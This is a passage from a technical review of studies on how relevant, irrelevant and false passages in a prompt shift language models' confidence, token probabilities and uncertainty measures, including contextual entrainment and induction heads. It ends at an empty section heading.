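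Stated confidence and sampling agreement also rose in all six cases. On SciQ, GPT-3.5's stated confidence rose from 0.851 to 0.943 while its accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.841. Its sampling agreement on GSM8K rose from 0.422 to 0.986. Kim and colleagues repeated the tests on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and confidence rose in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was stated confidence on TriviaQA, which fell from 0.909 to 0.881 even though accuracy improved.

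The statistical tests make these results look weaker than they are. For token probability, Kim and colleagues report a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They compared six averages, one for each combination of model and question set, instead of thousands of individual questions. The huge gains on GSM8K made the six differences very uneven, which weakens a t-test. All six averages rose, and a test that counts only the direction of change gives a p-value of 0.031. Pairing the scores question by question would have been better than either test.

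### Whose probability went up?

These token probabilities measure the model's confidence in its own best guess, which could change when the passage was added, so increases in them are not likelihood gains. On GSM8K, contrary evidence made GPT-3.5 much more confident in wrong answers. Its token probability rose from 0.218 to 0.738, while its accuracy fell from 9.8 to 2.8 percent.

Accuracy over many questions in the same data avoids this problem, because it estimates the average probability of the right answer in any wording the grading accepted. Kim and colleagues sampled replies at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, so on average the model gave the right answer as often as its probabilities implied.

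| Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without and with evidence | GPT-4o, without and with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.92 |
| TriviaQA | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| GSM8K | 0.10 to 0.96 | 0.25 to 0.97 |

These results are probably the study's most direct answer to whether evidence makes the right answer more likely. They are rough, since the grading of SciQ and TriviaQA accepted any reply that shared enough words with the reference, and GPT-4o's rise on TriviaQA amounts to about two questions out of 200. The instructions may also have differed between the runs with and without evidence, because the published prompt's request for a guess "based on the evidence" would make little sense in a run without any.

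This reading also changes one of the study's conclusions. Kim and colleagues concluded that the models do not reliably follow the Bayesian rule for contrary evidence, because false evidence had no consistent effect on confidence. But the rule concerns the probability of a fixed claim, such as the right answer. That probability did fall on average, as the rule requires, since accuracy fell on all six combinations of model and question set.

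The finding on irrelevant evidence still holds. A passage belonging to another question in the same set lowered both token probability and accuracy in all six cases. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SciQ, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.526. Passages from a different set, such as arithmetic solutions placed before science questions, left the results closer to the baseline. An instruction to answer from the evidence may have contributed to the drops, since it directs the model to look for an answer in a passage that has none.

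In another condition, Kim and colleagues kept the true passage and appended false versions of half its sentences. GPT-4o's token probabilities hardly changed, at 0.813 on SciQ, 0.910 on TriviaQA and 0.842 on GSM8K. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.961 with the true solution alone to 0.755. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models give more weight to correct than to incorrect information. Prior knowledge would help a model tell the two apart, which fits GPT-3.5's drop on GSM8K, since it could rarely solve those arithmetic problems unaided.

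The order of the sentences may also have contributed to the models' resistance, because the true ones came first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests this kind of effect by moving one piece of evidence among four positions in a context of ten items and filling the rest with the same neutral text. In four of the models tested, the evidence changed the model's belief more when it came first. Repeating Kim and colleagues' test with the false sentences first would show how much of the models' resistance came from the order.

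### Bad reasons and weak sources

Kim and colleagues' "coincidental" evidence for science and trivia questions was a guess or vague memory, such as a trivia player saying "hemoglobin" mainly because it sounds scientific. For GSM8K, it was incorrect working that reached the right final number.

On GSM8K, the faulty working raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.988, compared with 0.998 for correct working. Token probability was 0.933 with the faulty working and 0.932 with the correct working. GPT-3.5 apparently relied on the final number and very little on the steps leading to it. GPT-4o was more cautious, with a stated confidence of 0.83, lower than with no evidence, and a token probability of 0.540 instead of 0.865. This caution reduced its accuracy from 0.97 to 0.505, but only because the experimenters had made every faulty solution end in the right number. In ordinary use, bad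 working usually leads to a wrong answer, so GPT-4o's caution would be an advantage.

On the science and trivia questions, both models' stated confidence was slightly lower with coincidental evidence than with no evidence, even though their accuracy was higher. Token probability rose for both models on both sets of questions, to about the level it reached with good evidence or higher.

The test of evidence strength also gave different results for different confidence measures. Kim and colleagues wrote pairs of passages for SciQ questions. Both passages in a pair named the right answer, but they differed in source, detail, date, or whether they described an experiment or a casual observation. For a question about soils that come from volcanic ash, the stronger source might be a peer-reviewed study and the weaker one a gardener's blog. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, only stated confidence (p = 0.015)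 and sampling agreement (p = 0.038) were significantly higher with the stronger passages; token probability was not (p = 0.758). The difference between measures was also large for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| What differed | Stated confidence, stronger passage | Stated confidence, weaker passage | Token probability, stronger passage | Token probability, weaker passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.981 | 0.822 | 0.944 | 0.955 |
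| Detail | 0.976 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.942 |
| Date | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| Experiment or observation | 0.974 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.955 |

Gemini's sampling agreement was higher with the weaker passage on three of the four features, so that part of the finding did not replicate in a third model.

Token probability does not reflect the quality of the source, probably because the passage offers only one candidate answer. If a blog names only volcanic ash, "volcanic ash" is still the natural reply, because a poor source makes the claim less certain without making any other answer more likely. A model asked for a probability can give a lower one to reflect that uncertainty. If this explanation is right, token probability should vary with source quality when two passages name rival answers, but Kim and colleagues did not test this here.

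Stronger evidence also sometimes led to worse answers. When Gemini had to state its confidence as well as answer, it got 79.5 percent right with the more detailed passages and 87 percent right with the vaguer ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra detail makes the answer harder to extract, which fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that short articles had a larger effect.

### How prior knowledge limits the gain

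The largest gains in Kim and colleagues' results are on GSM8K, where the models could do little unaided, and the smallest are on TriviaQA, where they already knew most of the answers. Some of this difference comes from the ceiling described earlier. Extremely unlikely answers also gain little probability, so the rise is largest when the starting probability is fairly low. For example, evidence that multiplies the odds by 16 adds 0.41 to a probability of 0.05, 0.60 to one of 0.20 and 0.09 to one of 0.90.

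*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) reports this pattern in LLaDA-8B, a *diffusion* language model, which fills in hidden tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The experiment revealed more of the surrounding text and measured how the probability of the still-hidden tokens changed. Correct tokens that began with a probability between 0.05 and 0.10 gained 0.46 on average, those between 0.10 and 0.20 gained 0.51, and those above 0.90 gained only 0.01. The added text was more of the same document, not a passage chosen to support an answer, so the results show that tokens already near certainty have little room to gain but provide little information about how well the model uses evidence.

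Prior knowledge can also reduce the effect of a passage that contradicts it. The ceiling doesn't explain this, because an answer that starts at a probability of 0.95 has plenty of room to fall. Du and colleagues studied this effect in six Pythia models from 2023, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They expected a model to rely on what it had learned in training about Harry Potter and Voldemort, even when the context stated that the two had hugged, but to rely on the context for two strangers called Susie and Alia.

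For each of their 122 topics, such as capitals or official languages, they took 50 real names from a database and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They then wrote 600 short contexts per topic, some of them false, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz." The *susceptibility score* for a question about a name is the average persuasion score over all the contexts, so a high score means that context easily changes the model's answer.

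In Pythia-6.9b, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 topics with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which may have learned too little for familiarity to matter. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was only −0.23. The pattern was clearer in the highest scores, which very common names seldom reached, while scores for rare names ranged from low to high.

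Du and colleagues also compared relevant contexts, which mentioned the name in the question, with irrelevant ones. Relevant contexts changed the answers significantly more for 95 to 100 percent of open questions, depending on the model, and for 83 to 100 percent of yes-or-no questions. This shows that even small models from 2023 responded to whether a context was about the right subject, but not that they moved toward the right answer, because the persuasion score doesn't measure the direction of a change and a relevant context could be false. Changing a plain statement to "Definitely, the capital is …" tended to increase its effect on yes-or-no questions but not on open ones. Adding "not" changed the effect for most topics, though not in a consistent direction.

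Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight prior knowledge gets. They tested twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. First they recorded the probability of an answer v with no evidence in the prompt. Then a user or a software tool proposed v, and they recorded whether the model adopted it. They describe the result with an equation that compares v with any other answer y:

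log-odds of v over y, after = w × (log-odds of v over y, before) + effect of the evidence

For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, w is 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. In one of the paper's examples, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, but the correct answer is 127. Suppose a model initially favors 127 by 100 to 1, and the calculator's report is worth 10 to 1 in favor of 137. Under Bayes' rule, the model would still favor 127 by 10 to 1. With w at 0.4, the original odds count as only 100^0.4, or about 6.3 to 1, so the model ends up favoring 137 by about 1.6 to 1.

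Because w is above zero, a model more readily adopts an answer that it already considered plausible, which agrees with Du and colleagues. Because w is below 1, the model gives its prior knowledge less weight than it should. The same evidence can therefore help a weak model, which has little prior knowledge to lose, and harm a strong one. Kawada and Kellis also asked the models to check proposed answers in a separate prompt. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the answers that they had correctly rejected as invalid when checking them. A passage can thus make an answer more probable even when the model, asked separately, judges that answer invalid.

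### Measurements from 2026

Few published measurements cover the strongest models of late 2026, most of which don't return the necessary token probabilities. One alternative is to ask a model to state its probabilities in writing. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) had models write a probability for every candidate answer, read some evidence, and then write revised probabilities. Unlike Kim and colleagues' method, this keeps the candidates fixed, but it measures stated confidence rather than token likelihood.

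Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing answer likelihood in *StartLux-Decision*. Their models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, choose among listed options, and the probability of each option comes from the logit of its letter. They removed one of the supporting sentences for a claim in HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, or one of the supporting paragraphs for a question in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several passages. The probability of the supported answer fell in 90 to 97 percent of cases, by an average of 0.29 to 0.61 depending on the model and dataset. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed it by less than 0.015 on average.

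This is the clearest contrast between relevant and irrelevant text in any of these experiments, although an average near zero could hide rises and falls that cancel out. The result may not apply to general chatbots, because Zhuang and colleagues had trained the models on 0.8 to 2.7 million examples of such decisions, including questions about whether one text follows from another. Fact-checking also differs from ordinary question answering, because removing the key sentence can change the correct answer when the task is to judge whether a text supports a claim. A fall in probability may therefore show that the model is responding to what the text establishes, even if it would still have classified the claim itself as true.

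## What irrelevant and false passages do to confidence

Small open models often become less uncertain when they are given a passage that is unrelated to the question or that contradicts something they have learned well. A careful reader would be no surer of an answer after reading the unrelated passage, and would hesitate after reading the contradictory one.

### From no document to the right one

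In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation), Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral 7B on about 3,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers obscure people and things. They asked each question with no document, with a random one, with documents from three search methods, and with the right one.

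In each condition they sampled ten replies and computed seven measures of uncertainty, where a higher value means less confidence. *Predictive entropy* is the average negative log-probability of the replies. *Semantic entropy* first adds up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing. Each has a second version that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer. The other three use a separate model's ratings of how similar the replies are instead of token probabilities. They are 1 minus the average similarity, the average distance of the replies from their center, and an estimate of how many distinct meanings the replies contain.

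The table gives the PopQA averages for two of these measures.

| Document in the prompt | Llama2-chat, predictive entropy | Llama2-chat, distinct meanings | Mistral, predictive entropy | Mistral, distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 4.25 | 1.51 | 4.18 |
| Random | 1.11 | 2.28 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Found by matching words | 0.54 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Found by a neural network | 0.46 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
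| Found by words, then re-ranked | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Right | 0.34 | 1.17 | 0.51 | 1.08 |

Better documents generally lowered uncertainty more, but even a random document usually lowered it, without improving accuracy. Soudani and colleagues conclude that any context lowers uncertainty, which is slightly too strong, since a random document did so in 36 of 42 comparisons across the two models, three question sets and seven measures. All six exceptions were on TriviaQA, where predictive entropy rose from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2-chat and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral.

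Mistral's replies to PopQA questions agreed with one another as much after a random document as after the right one, with an average of 1.08 distinct meanings in both cases. But with a random document, the average distance from the center was 0.03 over all questions and 0.36 over questions whose answer had stayed the same. Since distances can't be negative, at most about a tenth of the answers can have stayed the same. Mistral may have kept replying that the document didn't contain the answer, though this is a guess. Ten replies of "not stated" would count as near certainty on any measure of agreement.

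The instructions also differed between prompts with and without a document. Without one, the only instruction was "Answer the question". With one, the instructions were to answer in at most ten tokens, using either the document or the model's memory. A length limit leaves fewer ways to word an answer, which could lower uncertainty. Some of the drop in Llama2-chat's uncertainty from 1.29 with no document to 1.11 with a random one may therefore come from the instructions. They can't explain the further drop to 0.34 with the right document, because the prompts for random and right documents used the same template.

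### Five rules for a good measure

Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a document is added to the prompt. The table applies them to the paper's example question, which asks for the name of Manchester United's stadium (Old Trafford), and adds the measured averages for Llama2-chat on PopQA. The documents came from the neural search method, except in the last row, where they were random.

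| Answer without and with the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford both times | Supports it | Fall | 0.74 to 0.41 | 2.03 to 1.14 |
| Wembley both times | Contradicts it | Rise | 0.82 to 0.59 | 2.09 to 1.27 |
| Wembley, then Old Trafford | Supports the new answer | Fall | 1.42 to 0.30 | 4.73 to 1.11 |
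| Old Trafford, then Wembley | Contradicts the new answer | Rise | 1.01 to 0.56 | 2.56 to 1.41 |
| The same both times | Is unrelated | Stay about the same | 0.90 to 0.91 | 2.27 to 2.22 |

Uncertainty fell in both cases where it should have risen. The falls were statistically significant for the number of distinct meanings but not for predictive entropy. When the model kept a wrong answer, the number of distinct meanings rose for only 7 percent of questions. The measures that give more weight to important tokens did no better.

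The results on TriviaQA were again partly different. When a document from the same search method led Llama2-chat to change a right answer to a wrong one, predictive entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.36, as it should under the rule. But when the model kept a right answer, entropy also rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74, although it should have fallen.

The rules assume that every document is correct and doesn't contradict itself, so in the main test Soudani and colleagues counted a document as contradicting any answer that didn't match the reference. An answer of "Wembley" would have counted as contradicted even if the search returned a page that said nothing about the stadium. A second test used a classifier to judge whether the document contradicted the answer, and the same two rules failed. The classifier's labels were also rough, because neutral documents counted as support.

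The first four cases also cover only about 1,080 of the 3,000 PopQA questions with this search method, judging by the published percentages. In nearly all the others, the model must have replaced one wrong answer with another, and the rules don't cover how uncertainty should change in that case.

### Why the average can fall while unchanged answers become less certain

The last row of the table seems to conflict with the earlier results. Random documents lowered Llama2-chat's predictive entropy from 1.29 to 1.11 over all PopQA questions, but raised it very slightly for questions whose answer stayed the same. Llama2-chat's uncertainty about unchanged answers rose in 19 of 21 comparisons across the three question sets. Mistral's also rose on TriviaQA and PopQA, but fell on six of the seven measures on Natural Questions.

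Both results can be true because the averages cover different questions. If the overall average fell by 0.18 while uncertainty about the unchanged answers rose, uncertainty about the changed answers must have fallen by more than 0.18. For example, if a fifth of the answers stayed the same, the average for the rest would have fallen from about 1.39 to 1.16.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why changed answers became more certain, so the explanation here is inference. The answers that changed were probably the ones the model knew least about. On PopQA, the unchanged answers started with a predictive entropy of 0.90, well below the overall 1.29. When a model has little idea of the answer, its ten replies contain many different guesses. Adding a document, even an unrelated one, can make the replies more alike. Words in the prompt tend to become more probable, so the replies may repeat a few names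 from the document, or they may say that the answer isn't there. The model is more likely to have known the answers that didn't change, and for those an unrelated document can do little except distract it.

The definition of "unchanged" adds to the difference because two answers counted as the same only if they matched exactly. "Old Trafford stadium" and "Old Trafford", for example, would count as different answers. The ten-token limit probably caused many such mismatches.

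A second conflicting result comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that irrelevant passages lowered stated confidence in five of six combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o's stated confidence on science questions, for instance, fell from 0.925 to 0.861. Token probability fell as well, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement.

Prior knowledge may explain more of the difference between the two studies. Kim and colleagues' models could answer most TriviaQA questions unaided, and on that shared question set, Soudani and colleagues' models also became less confident after an irrelevant document, as measured by predictive entropy. The studies differ most clearly on PopQA's obscure subjects. However, prior knowledge does not explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probability also fell on arithmetic problems, few of which it could solve unaided. The studies also used different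 kinds of passages. Kim and colleagues chose passages from the same field as the question, which are more distracting than random pages.

Irrelevant passages can lower one measure of confidence and leave another unchanged. When Gemini 1.5 Flash read irrelevant passages before TriviaQA questions, its stated confidence dropped from 0.909 to 0.450, while its token probability stayed at 0.882. Accuracy fell from about 85 percent to about 60 percent, so stated confidence moved in the right direction but fell too far, and token probability did not reflect the drop.

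### Ranking right and wrong answers

A general fall in uncertainty would do little harm if right answers still had lower uncertainty than wrong ones. AUROC tests this because it depends only on how uncertainty ranks the answers. Soudani and colleagues found that adding documents often reduced AUROC, except when the document was the right one. This may be because documents lower the uncertainty of both right and wrong answers, but by different amounts, which makes them harder to tell apart.

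Their correction multiplies the uncertainty of the answer given with the document by a factor that depends on whether the document supports it:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05 × same − 0.05 × old − 0.90 × new) × uncertainty

Here "same" is how closely the answers with and without the document agree in meaning, "old" is how well the document supports the answer given without it, and "new" is how well it supports the answer given with it. All three range from 0 to 1. The two support scores come from MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document backs a statement. Soudani and colleagues chose the coefficients on separate validation questions, aiming to satisfy the rules and raise AUROC.

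Suppose a model switches its answer from Wembley to Old Trafford when given a document, with an uncertainty of 0.60, and the document fully supports Old Trafford and not Wembley. The uncertainty is multiplied by 1.20 − 0.90 = 0.30, which lowers it to 0.18. If the model instead answers Wembley both with and without the document, again with an uncertainty of 0.60, and the document doesn't support Wembley, the factor is 1.15 and the corrected uncertainty is 0.69.

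The next table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy with documents from the neural search method.

| Question set | Llama2-chat, before | Llama2-chat, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.675 | 0.759 | 0.657 | 0.697 |
| TriviaQA | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.777 |
| PopQA | 0.638 | 0.725 | 0.685 | 0.701 |

Soudani and colleagues tested the correction on four measures with two models and three question sets, for a total of 24 comparisons. AUROC improved in every comparison except semantic entropy for Mistral on TriviaQA. Two other ways of checking support, a general textual entailment classifier and a comparison of token probabilities with and without the document, usually helped less.

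The improvement is doubtful evidence that following the rules makes a measure better, although Soudani and colleagues interpret it that way. On Natural Questions, the correction raised the AUROC of Llama2-chat's predictive entropy from 0.649 to 0.699, but the share of kept wrong answers that obeyed their rule fell from 48 to 37 percent. The correction can't do much for such answers, because it raises uncertainty by at most a fifth and the document has often lowered it by more. AUROC compares only answers given with documents, so it can improve even if their uncertainty relative to answers given without documents doesn't change. The gain probably comes mainly from MiniCheck's judgment of support, which has by far the largest coefficient. Ranking the answers by that judgment alone would show how much the uncertainty measure adds.

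The correction also assumes that documents are correct. If a page says that Manchester United play at Wembley, MiniCheck should classify the page as supporting "Wembley", and the correction will then make a wrong answer look more certain.

### Confident answers from false passages

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested false passages directly. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, along with the correct supporting passages from both datasets, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to be plausible but wrong. They then sampled 15 replies to each question with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b, a model built mainly for Arabic. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each reply matched the reference answer.

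The share of correct replies to each question clustered near 1 with correct passages and near 0 with false ones, and was more spread out without a passage. False passages therefore often made the models answer a question wrong nearly every time, rather than just making them switch between two answers.

Zhou and colleagues selected questions that a model answered mostly correctly without a passage (at least ten of 15 replies correct) and mostly incorrectly with a false one (at most five correct). On these questions, the distribution of uncertainty narrowed and shifted toward lower values with the false passage. They had expected uncertainty to rise, since the passage contradicted something the model seemed to know. The effect was strongest in Gemma and modest in Fanar, whose average uncertainty hardly changed. Uncertainty also fell when correct passages turned mostly wrong answers into mostly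 right ones, so a low value did not indicate whether the model had read a correct or a false passage.

This group contains only questions on which the false passage changed the model's answer, so the comparison leaves out those on which the model kept its answer and perhaps became less sure. The score was also the average of the lowest token uncertainties in each reply. These most predictable tokens may be the second half of a name or a word such as "of", whose predictability has little to do with whether the answer is right.

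Partly false passages cause a similar problem. When Kim and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the sentences in worked arithmetic solutions with false ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 80 percent and its average token probability was 0.877. When they replaced 80 percent, accuracy fell to 26 percent, but average token probability fell only to 0.765.

### The trouble with raw logits

Zhou and colleagues calculate uncertainty from raw logits, following *evidential deep learning*, which treats a high output score as a large amount of evidence for that output. One of their examples uses the question "Who is the president of the United States?" Without a passage, Qwen's top candidate for the next token was "Joe", with a logit of 30.62. After a passage claiming that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the top candidate was "Ol", the start of "Oliver", with a logit of 45.28. Zhou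 and colleagues interpret the higher logit as stronger evidence and therefore as overconfidence.

Their formula for *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, takes the K highest logits a₁ to a_K:

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

The value falls as the logits rise, even though only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. The first two rows below use the five logits that Zhou and colleagues report for each prompt and treat these as the only candidates. The last two rows are invented.

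| Logits | Probability of the top token | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No passage: 30.62, 25.87, 25.75, 20.35, 4.56 | 0.984 | 0.045 |
| False passage: 45.28, 32.04, 30.40, 28.60, 8.33 | 0.999998 | 0.033 |
| No passage, with 10 added to every logit | 0.984 | 0.031 |
| Five logits of 30 | 0.200 | 0.032 |

Adding 10 to every logit lowers the uncertainty more than the false passage did, but doesn't change the model's behavior. The five-way tie also scores as more certain than a 98 percent probability for "Joe". In the president example, ordinary probability also shows that the model became more confident, because "Ol" was more probable than "Joe" had been. For the experiment as a whole, though, the fall in uncertainty could partly reflect a general shift in the logits when the prompt contains a passage.

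The overall size of the logits might carry useful information even though softmax discards it. Zhou and colleagues' comparison gives this idea limited support. They tested how well different scores separated right from wrong answers for the three models on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), TriviaQA and a set of math problems. An established score built from raw logits had a higher AUROC than the average log-probability in only three of nine cases. For Gemma, its AUROC was 0.790 against 0.545 on TruthfulQA, but 0.611 against 0.806 on TriviaQA.

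Zhou and colleagues also trained *probes* to predict whether a reply was right. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it passes through the network's layers. The best probe overall used hidden states averaged over several tokens, which were chosen partly by their uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for average log-probability. On TriviaQA, the two were almost equal. The probe's AUROC was 0.765 for Fanar, 0.786 for Qwen and 0.818 for Gemma, compared with 0.774, 0.774 and 0.806 for average log-probability.

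These results don't show that a probe can catch the confident errors that false passages cause. Zhou and colleagues motivate the test with models that answer from memory, and they describe no false passages in it. A probe might, for example, have learned to recognize unfamiliar subjects, which would help with questions the model can't answer but not when a misleading passage accompanies a question about a familiar subject.

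### Error or obedience?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should resist a false passage. Zhou and colleagues mention a common distinction between *factuality* errors, which contradict reality, and *faithfulness* errors, which depart from the context or instructions. A model that repeats a false passage is faithful to the context but makes a factuality error, and Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure. Soudani and colleagues assume that the context is true, so their rules are designed for cases where faithfulness and factuality agree.

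The president example also shows why a model might be right to defer to a passage that contradicts its memory. Qwen's answer from memory, "Joe Biden", was already out of date, as Zhou and colleagues note. A true report that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election would have contradicted that answer as much as the false report did. Correcting old knowledge is one of the main reasons to give a model documents, and a model that rejected every contradiction couldn't be corrected this way. Some questions are also about the document itself. Someone who asks what notice period a contract sets wants the figure in the contract, even if it is unusual.

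However, most people who ask who the president is want the correct answer, even if a passage in the context gives a false one. Search results include mistakes, satire and pages written to mislead. If a model answers correctly without a passage, its knowledge should count against a false passage. Kawada and Kellis found that models give their prior knowledge less weight than Bayes' rule requires, which suggests that they defer too easily to the context. Zhou and colleagues add that when models work in several steps or pass messages to each other, a wrong answer can become the context for the next one.

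The instructions sometimes determine whether a model is wrong to follow a false passage. Kim and colleagues asked for a guess "based on the evidence", so a model that followed a false passage was roughly following instructions. Soudani and colleagues allowed the model to use its memory, so following the passage without question is harder to defend.

Even when a model is right to answer from the passage, its confidence score can mislead. The model can be nearly certain that a passage names Oliver Trump as president and much less certain that he is president. Anyone using the score to decide whether to believe the answer needs the model's confidence that the claim is true, but the probability of the next token may mostly reflect its confidence about what the passage says.

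A rise in confidence after a false passage prompts a switch to a wrong answer can be rational, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues expected. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that the river at Ludlow is the Teme and otherwise thinks it is the Severn, and that guidebooks are right 19 times out of 20. By Bayes' rule, the reader should be 99 percent sure of the Teme if the guidebook says Teme, and 83 percent sure of the Severn if it says Severn, which is still slightly above the original 80 percent. A fairer test would use questions the model can answer unaided and compare its confidence after a false passage with its confidence after a true one. If the two are equally high, the model's confidence doesn't reflect the conflict between the false passage and its unaided answer.

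Asking the model for its confidence may reveal some of this conflict. When Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash false solutions to arithmetic problems, only about 6 percent of its answers were right. Its token probability still rose from 0.826 to 0.907, but its stated confidence fell from 0.987 to 0.552.

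## Why words in the prompt become more probable regardless of relevance

An answer can gain probability just because its words appear in the passage. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) named this effect contextual entrainment and found it even when the passage was a single random word. When a passage quotes the answer, part of any measured likelihood gain may therefore come from entrainment.

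### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues tested five open models: GPT-2 XL from 2019, two sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 8B with and without training to follow instructions. They built prompts from a database of simple facts, using 15 relations such as a country's capital or a fruit's color. Each prompt was a context followed by a question and the start of its answer. They compared the next token's probabilities with and without the context.

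One question was "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with "orange" as the correct answer. It had four types of context:

- **Related:** a true fact of the same kind about something else, "On the inside, bananas are white."
- **Irrelevant:** a true fact of another kind, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- **Random:** a single word, "Promotion".
- **Counterfactual:** a related fact made false, "On the inside, bananas are green."

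None of these gives the color of a mango. The table shows probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all 15 relations. The "context word" is the word that could compete with the answer, such as "white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion".

| Context | Context word, without and with context | Correct answer, without and with context |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.0048 to 0.03 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Irrelevant | 0.00008 to 0.0025 | 0.38 to 0.35 |
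| Random | 0.0003 to 0.0035 | 0.38 to 0.34 |

The context word became more probable in all five models, and every increase was statistically significant. Niu and colleagues describe the rise as 10- to 100-fold. For random words, it was about tenfold in Llama 3.1 8B and a hundredfold in the version trained to follow instructions. But the words usually stayed improbable because their starting probabilities were so low. In Llama 3.1 8B, the random word's probability rose to only 0.0035, so the model would produce it about once in 280 tries.

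False contexts had a stronger effect than true ones. "Bananas are green" raised the logit of "green" more than "bananas are white" raised the logit of "white". The model can't simply have accepted a false claim about mangoes, because neither sentence mentions them. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment occurs whatever the context means, but that the meaning affects how strong it is.

Earlier work on BERT also found that the effect depends on which word is added. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took fill-in sentences that the large version of BERT had completed correctly and put one wrong word in front. For "Birds can ___", BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 0.61 and "talk" 0.06. For "Talk? Birds can ___", "talk" rose to 0.82 and "fly" fell to 0.08. In the largest group of facts, adding a random word such as "Dinosaurs?"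 made BERT get 22 percent of these sentences wrong. Adding a wrong answer that BERT already rated as plausible made it get 60 percent wrong, because a plausible word needs a much smaller boost to become the top answer. With 20 neutral sentences between the added word and the question, that figure was 41 percent.

Kassner and Schütze also found that BERT often ignored negation. Its top completion for "Birds cannot ___" was "fly", with a probability of about 0.74. BERT is far weaker than current models, but the example shows how a word can be probable because it is associated with the subject, even when the sentence makes it wrong.

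### Induction heads

The best-known copying mechanism in language models can't fully explain entrainment. That mechanism depends on *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. A head weights each earlier token by how well it matches the current one, using criteria learned in training, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current position. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

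Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated sequence. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, an *induction head* makes B more probable when A appears again. With the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each position about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now contains a record that "cat" came first.
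2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer searches for positions with that record and gives "sat" a high weight.
3. The induction head raises the logit of "sat". Once "sat" is in the text, the same steps make "on" more probable, and so on.

This works even for random strings of tokens, so the model does not need to have seen the phrase in training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models depend on these heads to predict artificial sequences. Setting the heads' output to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

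Unlike an induction head, entrainment does not need a repeated cue. The mango prompt ends in "They are", and neither word comes before "Promotion" in the context. "White" follows "are" in the related context's sentence about bananas, so induction may account for some of its rise. The random word is therefore the best evidence that entrainment is a separate effect.

The same heads can contribute to both induction and entrainment, so the two are better understood as different behaviors than as the work of separate sets of heads. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the earlier cue from prompts while keeping the word to be copied, its position and the final cue the same. Copying became weaker but did not disappear.

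None of these experiments shows why training produces entrainment, but the reason may be that ordinary writing repeats words. An article that mentions a promotion once is likely to mention it again, so a model trained to predict text should learn to expect repetition. That expectation is reasonable for predicting text, even though a word's appearance in the prompt is not evidence about the color of mangoes.

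### Switching off entrainment heads

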